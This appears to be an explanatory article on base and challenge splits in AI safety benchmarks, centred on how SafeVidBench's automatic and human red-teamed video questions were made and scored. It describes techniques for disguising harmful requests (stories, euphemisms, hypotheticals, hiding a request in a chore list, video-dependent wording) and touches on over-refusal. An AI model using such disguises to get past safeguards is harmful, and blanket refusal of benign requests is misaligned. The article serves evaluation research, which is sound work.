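# Base and challenge splits in AI safety benchmarks: automatic generation compared with human red-teamed rewriting

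## What base and challenge splits are, and why a benchmark has both

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers use it to estimate how often an AI model produces harmful output. Some safety benchmarks divide their prompts into a base split and a challenge split. The base split contains plainly worded harmful requests, usually written by a language model from a list of harms. The challenge split is harder, because its makers rewrote prompts, applied attacks to them or selected them so that models would fail more often. *SafeVid* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeVidBench, which has both splits and tests models that take video as input. People created its challenge split by rewriting the base split by hand.

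Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant that must never hand over a finished answer. One pupil types "What is 17 × 24?" Another types "Write a short scene in which a grocer counts 17 trays of 24 eggs and tells a customer the total." Both pupils want the number 408. The first prompt, like those in a base split, tests whether the assistant follows the rule at all. The second, like those in a challenge split, tests whether it still does so when the prompt doesn't look like homework.

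The scene is an intent-preserving rewriting of the sum, meaning that the wording changes but the request stays the same. The two prompts form a matched pair. Writing such scenes to find out where the assistant fails is called red-teaming. An assistant could easily pass this test by refusing every story with numbers in it, but it would then be refusing harmless requests, a fault researchers call over-refusal.

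Researchers score responses using a judge, a person or model that labels each response safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the share of responses labeled safe, so higher is better. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that get an unsafe response, so lower is better. If each prompt gets exactly one response, the two rates add up to 100%.

Attackers often make more than one attempt per prompt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts at each goal and counts any success will report a success rate of about 65%, compared with 10% for a single attempt on the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of attack success rates that measure different things or on measurements of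 low validity.

The base–challenge gap avoids some of this trouble because it compares a model with itself. It is the model's safety rate on the base split minus its rate on the challenge split, in percentage points. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity the Resilience Gap and compute it for jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on attacked ones, a gap of 7.57 points. They also found that their model judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. This error cancels out of the gap only if the judge makes it equally often on both splits.

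### How a model writes a base split

Automatic generation usually starts from a grid. The benchmark's designers list the harms they care about and the settings where they could come up, then pair every harm with every setting, so 20 harms and 30 settings make 600 cells. For each cell, a language model receives a definition of the harm and a description of the setting, and writes several candidate prompts. A filter, which can be the same model with a different instruction, then keeps the best. Wang and colleagues made the base split of SafeVidBench roughly this way.

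Generating prompts automatically takes little human work. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a chain of seven AI agents to build a safety benchmark of 23,446 prompts in four days, although people had chosen some of the settings and written the tools. Few people would write that many prompts by hand. The prompts cover 265 narrow kinds of harm. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. People had written 70 of them by hand, mostly the researchers who made the datasets. Datasets with at most a thousand entries tended to be handwritten. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 onwards, 21 were generated entirely by language models.

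A grid also makes topic coverage even, with a similar number of prompts for every kind of harm and setting. This evenness comes from the grid rather than from automatic generation. Zhu and colleagues, who did not use a grid, started from about two million harmful texts, nearly half of them from older benchmarks, and used one agent to write extra prompts for categories that had few. Their finished set still has 7,552 prompts on toxicity and 1,069 on child and sexual harms.

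A grid tends to miss wording coverage, the range of ways in which the prompts phrase the same request. A model that gets near-identical instructions 600 times will probably write 600 similarly structured prompts, each naming its harm openly. Adding cells to the grid adds topics but doesn't make the wording more varied. The refusal benchmark *SORRY-Bench* (2024) separates topic coverage from wording coverage. For topic coverage, it has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. For wording coverage, it has a further 8,800 prompts, made by applying 20 changes of linguistic form to the 440. A designer can increase either kind of coverage alone.

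Automatic generation can produce varied wording, but someone has to ask for it. Zhu and colleagues had one agent rephrase prompts in the voice of a randomly chosen character, such as a teacher or a gambler, and translate them into eight languages. To remove redundancy, a later agent deleted any prompt whose numerical representation was too similar to another's. This may well have removed some of the paraphrases too, since two phrasings of one request are similar almost by definition.

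### Three ways to make the harder set

The most direct way to build a challenge split is to rewrite the base prompts. A person or a model rewords each one to make the same request less openly, which produces a set of matched pairs. This takes labour, and any given rewrite may have changed the request itself.

Designers can also run the base prompts through attack techniques that have already worked on some model, instead of composing a new disguise for each prompt. Maple and colleagues took 264 plain prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, and transformed them with twelve published techniques, one of which they later left out of the results. They treat hazard and attack as separate dimensions, so any technique can be combined with any hazard, and a rise in failures can be traced to one or the other. This method also gives matched pairs. However, the wording can vary only as much as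 the techniques do, and a developer who knows which techniques were used can train a model against them. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private partly for that reason.

In selection, the designers run a large pool of prompts through one or more models and keep those on which the models fail, without rewriting them. This is called model-in-the-loop collection. Zhu and colleagues used it in their pipeline. They tried every prompt on a random set of language models and discarded the prompts that never produced a harmful response, on the grounds that existing safeguards already catch them. Selection is quick, but it doesn't produce matched pairs, so the remaining prompts may differ from the rejected ones in topic, length or language as well as in how well their harm is hidden.

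The best-known "easy" and "challenge" sets were made by selection and have nothing to do with safety. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC (distinct from the later ARC-AGI puzzles), which divides 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests into an Easy Set of 5,197 and a Challenge Set of 2,590. A question entered the Challenge Set only if two simple programs both answered it wrongly. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other picked the option whose words most often appear near the words of the question. A question about what a barometer measures went into the Easy Set because many sentences on the web mention barometers and air pressure together. A question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking went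 into the Challenge Set. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" appears more often near "hardness".

Clark and colleagues split the questions because simple programs can solve much of a test written for children. Scores on the whole test may then rise even if systems improve only on the easy questions. Their baseline results supported this reasoning. Some systems scored up to 61% on the Easy Set, but none did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set.

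A set made by selection is hardest for the systems used to select it. ARC's Challenge questions were hard for two particular programs, but they were not clearly meant for older children than the Easy questions. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and the other grades are also distributed similarly. The search program scored near zero on the Challenge Set by construction, but its score rose to about the level of guessing when Clark and colleagues gave it a different body of text to search. The scoring method can also add difficulty. *In Case You Missed It* (2024), a paper on ARC and similar multiple-choice tests, argues that common evaluation practice makes models look worse at reasoning than they are, and that fairer methods dramatically shrink some of the reported performance gaps.

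### Saturation

Designers build both splits because benchmarks become saturated, which means most models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the statistical error of that difference to get a ratio R. The saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the top five models are within noise of each other and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On a test of 1,000 questions, a best score of 98% and a fifth-best score of 97% give an index of about 0.94 under their error formula. If the fifth-best score were 90%, the index would be about 0.16. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

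In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues used a simpler rule and included many safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. They dropped four for this reason: BoolQ, IMDB, CIVICS and the stereotype part of DecodingTrust. Four others are not counted in the 56 because the researchers stopped collecting data on them early, when they already looked saturated: SALAD-Bench (a safety benchmark for language models), RealToxicityPrompts, BOLD and WorldValuesBench. MoralChoice has an easy subset of clear moral dilemmas and a hard subset of ambiguous ones. The easy subset saturated first, so the researchers discarded it and kept the hard one.

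SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, passed the same screen, so some safety tests still separated the models. But the panel ranged from models with half a billion parameters to some of the largest, and a mixed panel spreads scores out. The strongest current models alone might well score about the same on these prompts.

Akhtar and colleagues have some evidence that human writing keeps a benchmark useful for longer, since expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. They treat this evidence cautiously because the groups also differ in age, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The fully machine-written benchmarks in their sample also showed low saturation, but they were all fairly new.

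### Why the plain prompts stay

A saturated base split is still worth keeping. A score near 100% is the goal for plain harmful requests, and as Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task. The base split also serves as a baseline for interpreting challenge scores. For example, two models might both have a safety rate of 60% on a challenge split. If one scores 97% on the base split, it refuses most open requests but often fails when they are disguised. If the other scores 63%, it answers more than a third of harmful requests even when they are undisguised, so it needs a very different fix. Maple and colleagues keep their plain prompts for this purpose, and they warn that a model with weak baseline safety can show a *smaller* drop under attack.

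The base split is also useful for catching regressions, where a new version of a model loses something the old version could do. With 500 prompts, a base score near 99% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points for a challenge score near 60%. A three-point drop would therefore stand out on the base split but could easily be chance on the challenge split.

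Matched pairs also let a developer look for the cause of a single failure. If the model fails on both prompts, the cause is probably the topic, and if it fails only on the disguised one, the cause is probably the disguise. Sometimes a model fails only on the plain prompt. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses overall under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues do not know why. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or the judge may have erred. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains, which is why Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

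## SafeVidBench: how its automatic and human-rewritten sets were made

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released SafeVid as a preprint in May 2025 and later published it at NeurIPS. The project includes a training dataset, SafeVid-350K, a training procedure that uses it, and SafeVidBench, the benchmark for testing models before and after that training.

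The project addresses a failure in which a model refuses a harmful request in text alone but answers the same request when a relevant video comes with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "mismatched generalization". Developers train these models on huge collections of video but teach them to refuse mostly with text and still images, so the models' abilities carry over to video better than their refusals do. The preprint illustrates this with one example, in which the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video gives dangerous instructions.

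In *From Evaluation to Defense*, a separate group (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 11,400 video-query pairs and found that adding video lowered safety by 34.2% on average. SafeVidBench's results can't confirm this figure, because Wang and colleagues report no run of its questions without the videos. They did test the same models on text-only benchmarks, but those contain different questions.

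### From a video to a question

Wang and colleagues describe their automatic method in full only for SafeVid-350K, the training data. They call the method behind the base split "analogous", so this section covers SafeVid-350K first.

The videos came from InternVid-10M-FLT, a public collection of YouTube clips with captions. Wang and colleagues dropped clips that were no longer available or had captions of ten words or fewer, and took at most 50,000 from each of the collection's own categories. GPT-4 then used the captions and original categories to sort the clips into 30 types of scene, such as forest, urban area, lab and fighting game. Another model, VideoCLIP, turned each clip into a numerical representation. For each scene, the researchers averaged these representations and kept the clips closest to the average. This left 12,377 clips, a little over 400 per scene. The selection keeps the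 scenes distinct but removes unusual footage, so a forest clip in this dataset probably shows a very typical forest.

Next, three video models (LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5) each described every clip. GPT-4 merged the three descriptions into one, resolving contradictions and removing repetition and details that seemed invented. A language model then wrote the questions from the merged description instead of the video. If all three models missed something in a clip, no question could refer to it except by chance. Versions of the same three models were later tested on the benchmark, so the automatic questions lean towards things that the tested models can detect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their method is only as good as the descriptions and may miss subtle visual or temporal cues.

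The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Pro to write the questions, partly because it was less likely than other models to refuse. For each question, it received the description of a clip, the type of scene, and the definition of one narrow kind of harm. It wrote three candidate questions likely to draw a response that fits the definition, rated them for fluency, relevance, clarity and strength as an attack, and kept the best one. It did this for every kind of harm on every clip. The 350,000 questions cover 12,377 clips, or about 28 questions per clip, so there must have been roughly 28 kinds of harm. Some of these concern unhelpful or dishonest answers, such as factual errors, rather than harm in the usual sense.

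The base questions aren't as blunt as they could be, because Gemini kept the candidate it rated most likely to work. Wang and colleagues describe the base split as "everyday adversarial questions". If it had contained the bluntest version of each request, models would presumably have refused more of it, and the base–challenge gap would have been larger. Gemini rated the candidates without trying them on a target model, so this isn't model-in-the-loop collection.

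### Where the number 1,380 comes from

Wang and colleagues used new videos and new questions for the benchmark, and kept only the narrow harms that fall under "harmless" in their scheme of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The base split has 1,380 questions, two for each of these harms in each of the 30 scenes, which implies 23 narrow harms.

Gemini 2.0 Pro probably wrote the base split too, but this is an inference from the word "analogous". The preprint names Gemini as the question writer only for the training data. It is also unclear how one question per cell became two. The researchers may have kept the two best candidates for one clip, or the best candidate for each of two clips.

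The published scores give some idea of how the 23 harms divide into the seven broad categories that Wang and colleagues report. A safety rate of 23.33% for extreme threats, for example, fits 14 safe responses out of 60. Working through the other columns in the same way gives these sizes:

| Broad category | Narrow harms implied | Questions implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 6 | 360 |
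| Illegal activities | 5 | 300 |
| Toxicity | 4 | 240 |
| Individual harm | 3 | 180 |
| Data protection | 3 | 180 |
| Civic virtue | 2 | 120 |
| Extreme threat | 1 | 60 |

These add up to 24 harms and 1,440 questions, which is one harm too many. One narrow harm is most likely counted in two broad categories, since the models' overall averages fit a total of 1,380 questions.

So the base split covers narrow harms evenly but broad ones unevenly. Discrimination has six times as many questions as extreme threats, which many people would consider worse. A score on 60 questions is also noisy, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points when the score is near 50%.

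Wang and colleagues don't say how many videos the benchmark contains. It could have as few as 30, if all 46 questions about a scene share one clip, or as many as 1,380, if each question has its own. With fewer clips, the questions would be less independent, because a model that misreads one clip might get dozens of questions wrong.

### What the training data has in common with the test

In SafeVid-350K each question also has two answers. Wang and colleagues used whatever LLaVA-NeXT-Video produced as the rejected answer, because they knew the model was prone to unsafe responses. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer from the question, the description of the clip, the rejected answer and guidelines. Under these guidelines, it had to put safety first, stay true to the description, and explain the risk and suggest safer alternatives instead of simply refusing.

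The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), moves a model's probabilities towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It minimizes the loss −log σ(β(log *a* − log *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and σ is the logistic function. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The researchers froze the part of the model that processes video frames, so training changed how the model responds without changing how it encodes the video.

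The benchmark shares harm definitions, scene types and probably the question writer with the training data, but no videos or questions. A model trained on SafeVid-350K has therefore been trained on many questions very similar to those in the base split. The challenge split covers the same topics, but people rewrote its questions, so it's a better test of whether the training carries over to unfamiliar wording.

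### Rewriting the questions by hand

For the challenge split, annotators trained in adversarial prompting and AI safety rewrote every base question. They were instructed to make each question subtler and harder while keeping its harmful intent. Wang and colleagues list five techniques the annotators used.

Suppose a model must never help children take biscuits without permission. A clip shows a mother putting a biscuit tin on a high shelf, leaving the kitchen and coming back a minute later. The base question is "How can I take a biscuit from that tin without my mother finding out?"

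One technique is to hide the goal in a story about a character who has it, so that the model has to supply the character's method to finish the story. Another is to replace the words that name the harm with euphemisms or vaguer terms. A third is to ask what somebody could do in a hypothetical situation, so that nobody seems to be planning anything.

The annotator can also make the request a sub-task of a larger, acceptable task. The biscuit question might become "Write detailed instructions for my chores in this kitchen: sweep the floor, take down the tin and put it back exactly as it was, water the plant." Most of these chores are fine, and a model that judges the list by its overall purpose will probably help with all of them. A careful model could still find the problem from the text and the clip, because the list mentions the tin.

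The remaining technique relies on details of the video, including the order of events. An annotator might write, "What could I do between the moment she leaves and the moment she comes back, so that the shelf looks the same as before?" This version doesn't mention a tin, a biscuit or a mother, so to interpret the question, the model has to identify what she put on the shelf and connect it with her absence.

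A safe response to such a question is hard to interpret. A model that misunderstands the video might suggest dusting the shelf, and a judge would label that response safe even though the model never recognized the request. Weak video understanding could therefore raise a model's safety rate on these questions, since a model that understands the clip well enough to work out the request has more opportunity to fail.

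The other four techniques would work just as well on a model that only reads text. If the annotators mostly used those four, the challenge split adds difficulty that has little to do with video. Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions use each technique, and their list may be incomplete, since they introduce it with the word "include". Readers therefore can't work out from the published results how much of the base–challenge gap comes from each technique, whereas Maple and colleagues could do this for the attacks in their jailbreak benchmark.

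*Video-SafetyBench* makes a narrower contrast than SafeVidBench. Its 2,264 video-query pairs cover 48 kinds of harm, and each combines a synthetic video with either an openly malicious query or one that looks harmless but still triggers harmful behaviour. The two kinds of query differ mainly in whether the text reveals the malice, whereas SafeVidBench mixes at least five kinds of disguise.

### What stays the same between the splits

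The two splits of SafeVidBench cover the same topics. Each of the 690 combinations of harm and scene has two base questions and two rewritten ones, so any harm missing from the list of 23 is missing from both splits. People writing freely might have thought of new dangers while watching the clips, but the annotators' job was to reword existing requests. The challenge split therefore adds only one new wording per request, while SORRY-Bench has 20 variants of each instruction.

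The questions form matched pairs, so a model can't score lower on the challenge split just because that split has more questions about illegal activities. The challenge questions may still be longer, since a story or a list of chores takes more words than a direct question.

The comparison also depends on whether the annotators kept the intent of each question. Suppose that 10% of the rewrites, 138 questions, became harmless, and that every model answers those safely. A model with a safety rate of 60% on the remaining questions would then score 64% on the whole split, and its gap would look four points too small. The gap would look too large if some rewrites became milder requests that a model has no good reason to refuse, but the judge still labeled the answers unsafe.

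A second annotator could check for this by watching each clip, reading the rewritten question without seeing the original, and writing down what it asks for. Wang and colleagues report no such check in the preprint, which has no appendix. They also don't report how many annotators there were, or whether the annotators tested drafts on a model and kept the ones that worked. If the annotators did, the challenge split would be partly a product of model-in-the-loop collection. The benchmark also has no machine-rewritten version of the same questions, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of human rewriting from that of rewriting in general.

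Other researchers could settle some of these questions by reading the matched pairs, but Wang and colleagues announced a public release of only the training data. The account that hosts SafeVid-350K on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has no separate entry for SafeVidBench.

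## SafeVidBench: what the two sets showed

Wang and colleagues ran sixteen existing models, six commercial and ten with downloadable weights, on both splits of SafeVidBench. They then trained two of the ten on SafeVid-350K and tested them again. GPT-4o, itself one of the sixteen, judged every response. The table gives average safety rates for twelve of the models before this training, ordered by base score.

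| Model | Base (%) | Challenge (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.49 | 75.94 | 13.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.75 | 88.91 | −1.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.39 | 60.61 | 16.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.03 | 59.78 | 17.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 76.92 | 59.41 | 17.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.23 | 57.83 | 13.40 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 62.03 | 51.88 | 10.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 61.81 | 56.52 | 5.29 |
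| GPT-4o | 55.34 | 55.74 | −0.40 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 53.99 | 46.23 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.97 | 44.67 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.61 | 34.13 | 3.48 |

Across all sixteen models, the mean safety rate was 63.1% on the base split and 54.4% on the challenge split, a gap of 8.7 points.

Wang and colleagues write that all models score lower on the challenge split, but in their own table Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini score slightly higher on it. Claude gave 16 more safe responses out of 1,380, which could easily be chance, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 238 fewer. The annotators' rewriting seems to have made no measurable difference to the average scores of these three models, which are half of the commercial models tested.

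The challenge split hardly changed the order of the models. None of the sixteen moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two splits is 0.97. The main change was at the top, where Gemini 1.5 Pro led the base split by less than two points and Claude led the challenge split by 13 points.

The challenge split narrowed the differences among mid-ranked models, although designers often add a harder split to widen them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the two larger Qwen models, LLaVA-OneVision and GPT-4o scored from 55% to 77% on the base split, but all six scored between 55% and 61% on the challenge split. The base split was not saturated, since the best model still failed about one question in ten.

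### Opposite movements inside the averages

GPT-4o's average score barely changed between the two sets, but its scores in individual categories changed more. The table compares it with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had the largest gap of the sixteen models.

| Category | GPT-4o, base (%) | GPT-4o, challenge (%) | Flash Thinking, base (%) | Flash Thinking, challenge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
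| Individual harm | 43.93 | 49.44 | 83.12 | 61.67 |
| Data protection | 38.20 | 61.45 | 80.89 | 62.92 |
| Civic virtue | 71.67 | 71.67 | 58.88 | 66.95 |
| Toxicity | 56.03 | 53.14 | 87.22 | 54.85 |
| Discrimination | 82.40 | 74.44 | 70.59 | 74.37 |
| Illegal activities | 34.34 | 36.33 | 73.97 | 43.73 |
| Extreme threat | 45.61 | 28.33 | 96.67 | 46.55 |

With the rewritten questions, GPT-4o's score rose 23 points on data protection and fell 17 on extreme threats. Data protection has about 180 questions, so the gain raised the average by roughly three points. Extreme threats have only 60, so the loss lowered it by less than one. An eight-point loss on discrimination, the largest category, offset most of the remaining gain. The average therefore changed little, although rewriting seems to have made the model safer on one kind of harm and less safe on another.

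The gain on data protection is odd because the base score was so low. Only GPT-4o mini did worse on the plain data-protection questions. Even Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had the lowest average on both splits, scored 41.11% on them. GPT-4o mini also gained about 11 points in this category, so the two OpenAI models probably share whatever caused the change. Twelve of the other fourteen models scored lower after the rewriting, which suggests that the annotators didn't accidentally make these requests milder. Perhaps the OpenAI models treated the plain questions as ordinary requests and only the elaborately worded ones as suspicious, a possibility similar to one Maple and colleagues raised for their jailbreak results. Checking this would require reading the models' responses.

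Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the largest drop of any model in any category, from 96.67% to 46.55% on extreme threats. But it gained eight points on civic virtue and four on discrimination.

Averaged over the sixteen models, rewriting lowered scores most on toxicity, by 13 points, and least on civic virtue, by 3.4. Scores on extreme threats, illegal activities and data protection each fell by close to 10 points. Requests for toxic content may be easier to recognize by their vocabulary than other requests, in which case euphemisms would disguise them most.

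### Missing responses

Some of the published percentages can't come from a full set of questions. GPT-4o's base score on extreme threats is 45.61%, which matches 26 responses out of 57 but no whole number out of 60. Similar arithmetic on the rest of that row suggests about two dozen responses are missing. Wang and colleagues don't mention them. Commercial services sometimes block requests or return errors, and the researchers may have dropped those cases. If so, they may have understated how safe the service is, since a user whose request is blocked gets nothing harmful.

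For GPT-4o, the missing responses are too few to matter much. Even if all three missing responses on extreme threats had been unsafe, the base score would be 43.3%, still 15 points above the challenge score.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is a more serious case. Its challenge scores fit question totals that are five-sixths of the full number in every category, such as 150 on individual harm, 100 on civic virtue and 50 on extreme threats. Its average fits 697 safe responses out of 1,150. The simplest explanation is that five of the 30 scenes are missing. On the base split, the scores of both Gemini 2.0 models fit the same reduced totals, such as 107 civic-virtue questions instead of 120. Particular questions or clips probably caused the problem, because random errors would be unlikely to remove the same number of questions from each category for both models.

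Gemini 2.0 Flash is missing 230 challenge responses, so its two averages come from different subsets of the benchmark, and some base questions have no rewritten partner in the comparison. Its published fall of 16.78 points is therefore less reliable than the gaps for models with complete results, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Even if all the missing responses had been safe, though, the model would have scored 67.2%, ten points below its published base score. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose challenge results look nearly complete, had a fall close to Flash's published one.

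### Why some models fell further than others

Part of the difference arises because models with higher base scores had further to fall. Qwen2.5-VL-3B already failed most of the plain questions, so the rewriting had fewer safe responses to turn unsafe. Among the fifteen models other than Claude, the correlation between base score and gap is 0.79. Including Claude, which had a high base score and did not fall, lowers it to 0.47. GPT-4o also fits the pattern poorly. Its score stayed level, while MiniCPM-o 2.6, with a base score only three points higher at 58.26%, fell by 11 points.

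Another possibility is that the base split favours Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Pro probably wrote the questions, and its familiar phrasing may make it easier for models from the same family to recognize them as harmful. Human rewriting would remove that advantage. At first glance, the averages fit this explanation, since the three Gemini models fell by 16 points on average and the other thirteen by 7.

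Most of this difference disappears among models with similar base scores. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.03% on the base split, between the two Gemini 2.0 models, and its fall of 17.25 points was also between theirs. One Qwen result can't rule out favouritism, but it shows that a gap this large can arise in a model from a different family than the question writer.

The category scores are also evidence against a general advantage from familiarity with the question writer's style. If one model wrote the questions in all seven categories, that familiarity should help in each of them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 61.68% on civic virtue and 66.76% on discrimination in the base split. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored higher on both, although its overall base average was 23 points lower.

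Generating the questions with Gemini could even have worked against Gemini models. Gemini kept the candidate questions it rated most likely to succeed, and those ratings might reflect weaknesses it shares with other Gemini models. A direct test would be to have another developer's model write a second base split from the same harms, scenes and clips. If each developer's models did relatively better on the questions written by their own developer's model, that would be good evidence of favouritism.

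The scores show no clear advantage for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, which might also have benefited because they probably described the benchmark's clips. The gaps in these three families range from 3.48 to 17.25 points, and the other models' gaps cover a similar range.

#### The judge

GPT-4o judged its own responses along with everyone else's. If it was equally lenient towards itself on both splits, it would have raised both of its scores and left the gap between them about the same. It ranked eleventh of sixteen on the base split, so either it was not very lenient or its own responses were poor.

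A shared blind spot is more worrying. If GPT-4o fails to detect the harm in a disguised question and answers it, it may miss the harm again when judging the answer and label it safe. This would hide the failures that the challenge split is meant to find. It would affect every model's score to some extent, but the effect would be largest for GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini.

This could help explain why the two OpenAI models didn't fall on average. But it can't easily explain Claude's result, and GPT-4o labeled its own responses on extreme threats unsafe more often after the rewriting. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4o's labels with those of humans or a second judge. They also don't say whether the judge saw the video, which would matter for questions whose harm depends on what the video shows. A judge from another developer could relabel the stored responses without anyone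 rerunning the models.

#### What other video tests add

Results from other benchmarks suggest that the general fall isn't unique to SafeVidBench. *Video-SafetyBench* reports an average attack success rate of 67.2% for videos paired with harmless-looking questions. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 5,020 video samples from that benchmark and two others. The average attack success rate was 35.84% when harmful videos came with openly harmful questions and 48.33% when they came with harmless-looking questions on the same topic.

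Here too, the harmless-looking questions worked better on all but one of the six models. The exception was MiniCPM-V-4.5, where the attack success rate fell from 64.2% to 55.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also in this study, the rate rose by 15.3 points, from 27.4% to 42.7%. This is close in size to its fall of 17.25 points on SafeVidBench, although the questions came from a different source. It strengthens the case that the model is unusually sensitive to how openly a question states the harm, whoever wrote the question.

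Zhang and colleagues also separated refusals from harmless answers that weren't refusals, whereas SafeVidBench counts both as safe. When the questions were disguised to look harmless, refusals dropped from 53.05% to 14.22% and harmless answers rose from about 11% to 37%, so most of the safe responses to disguised questions weren't refusals. If the models tested on SafeVidBench behaved similarly, a challenge score of 60% could include many harmless answers, perhaps given because the model didn't recognise the question's harmful purpose.

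To check whether the models understood the videos, the researchers asked them to label and summarize the clips. The labels were 91.4% accurate on average, but models with more accurate labels weren't consistently safer on harmless-looking questions. InternVL3.5-8B had the most accurate labels, at 95.5%, and still gave harmful responses to 49.1% of these questions. Poor understanding of the video doesn't seem to be the main cause of these failures, although recognizing what a clip shows is easier than seeing how a question could exploit it.

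Zhang and colleagues then measured how closely each model's internal state resembled one that goes with refusing. They averaged the model's internal states over a refusal group of prompts and over other prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". A state scores higher the further it lies along this direction. In all six models, a harmful video scored lower with a harmless-looking question than with an openly harmful one. For InternVL3.5-8B, the scores were −0.16 and 30.15.

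This suggests that the models refuse mainly in response to harm in the text, and less to harm in the video. SafeVidBench's annotators removed open harm from the text, so one would expect a fall. But the internal scores don't predict its size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two scores were −0.13 and −0.12, a small difference even on that model's narrow scale, although its behaviour changed a great deal. The researchers also did not measure internal scores for Claude or the GPT-4o models, whose lack of a fall most needs explaining.

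### Training on SafeVid-350K

The training experiment is where the two splits disagree most usefully. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one pass through the preference data, with these results:

| Model | Base (%) | Challenge (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, before | 53.99 | 46.23 | 7.76 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, after | 96.38 | 85.94 | 10.44 |
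| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 77.03 | 59.78 | 17.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 95.87 | 89.78 | 6.09 |

Both models improved greatly on both splits. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than any of the sixteen untrained models on either split, including Claude.

The base split is a weak test of whether this training generalizes, because its questions closely resemble the training questions. A model that learned only to be careful with one writer's style would do well on the base split and much worse on the challenge split.

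The results suggest that the models learned something more general, but less than the base split alone would indicate. Training reduced LLaVA-NeXT-Video's unsafe responses from 635 to 50 on the base split (92%) and from 742 to 194 on the challenge split (74%). Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unsafe responses fell by 82% on the base split and 75% on the challenge split. After training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video was slightly safer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the base split but almost four points behind on the challenge split.

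The gap between base and challenge scores would by itself be a poor guide to whether training worked. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's gap widened by almost three points, even though its challenge score rose by 40.

After training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's remaining failures were concentrated in the more dangerous categories. On extreme threats, it scored 93.33% in the base split but only 68.33% in the challenge split, where 19 of its 60 responses were unsafe. On discrimination, the two scores were within two points of each other. The base split alone showed no serious weakness in any category.

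Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, from 0.3% of the dataset (about 1,000 pairs) to all of it. Base scores rose substantially with the first 10–20% of the data and more slowly after that. Challenge scores improved more steeply and gained more from the larger amounts. The researchers conclude that a model can learn basic refusals from a moderate amount of data but needs more to resist sophisticated attacks. A ceiling effect probably explains part of this difference, because a model that already scores above 90% on the base split has little room to improve there and more room on the challenge split.

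These gains may also be overstated because GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in the training data and GPT-4o, from the same developer, judged the results. Training taught the two models to answer as GPT-4 would, and GPT-4o may be more likely to label that style of answer safe. Human labels on a sample of responses from before and after training would show how much this affects the measured gains.

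#### Tests outside the benchmark

Even the challenge split covers the same harms and types of scene as the training data, so the researchers also tested the trained models on text and still-image benchmarks.

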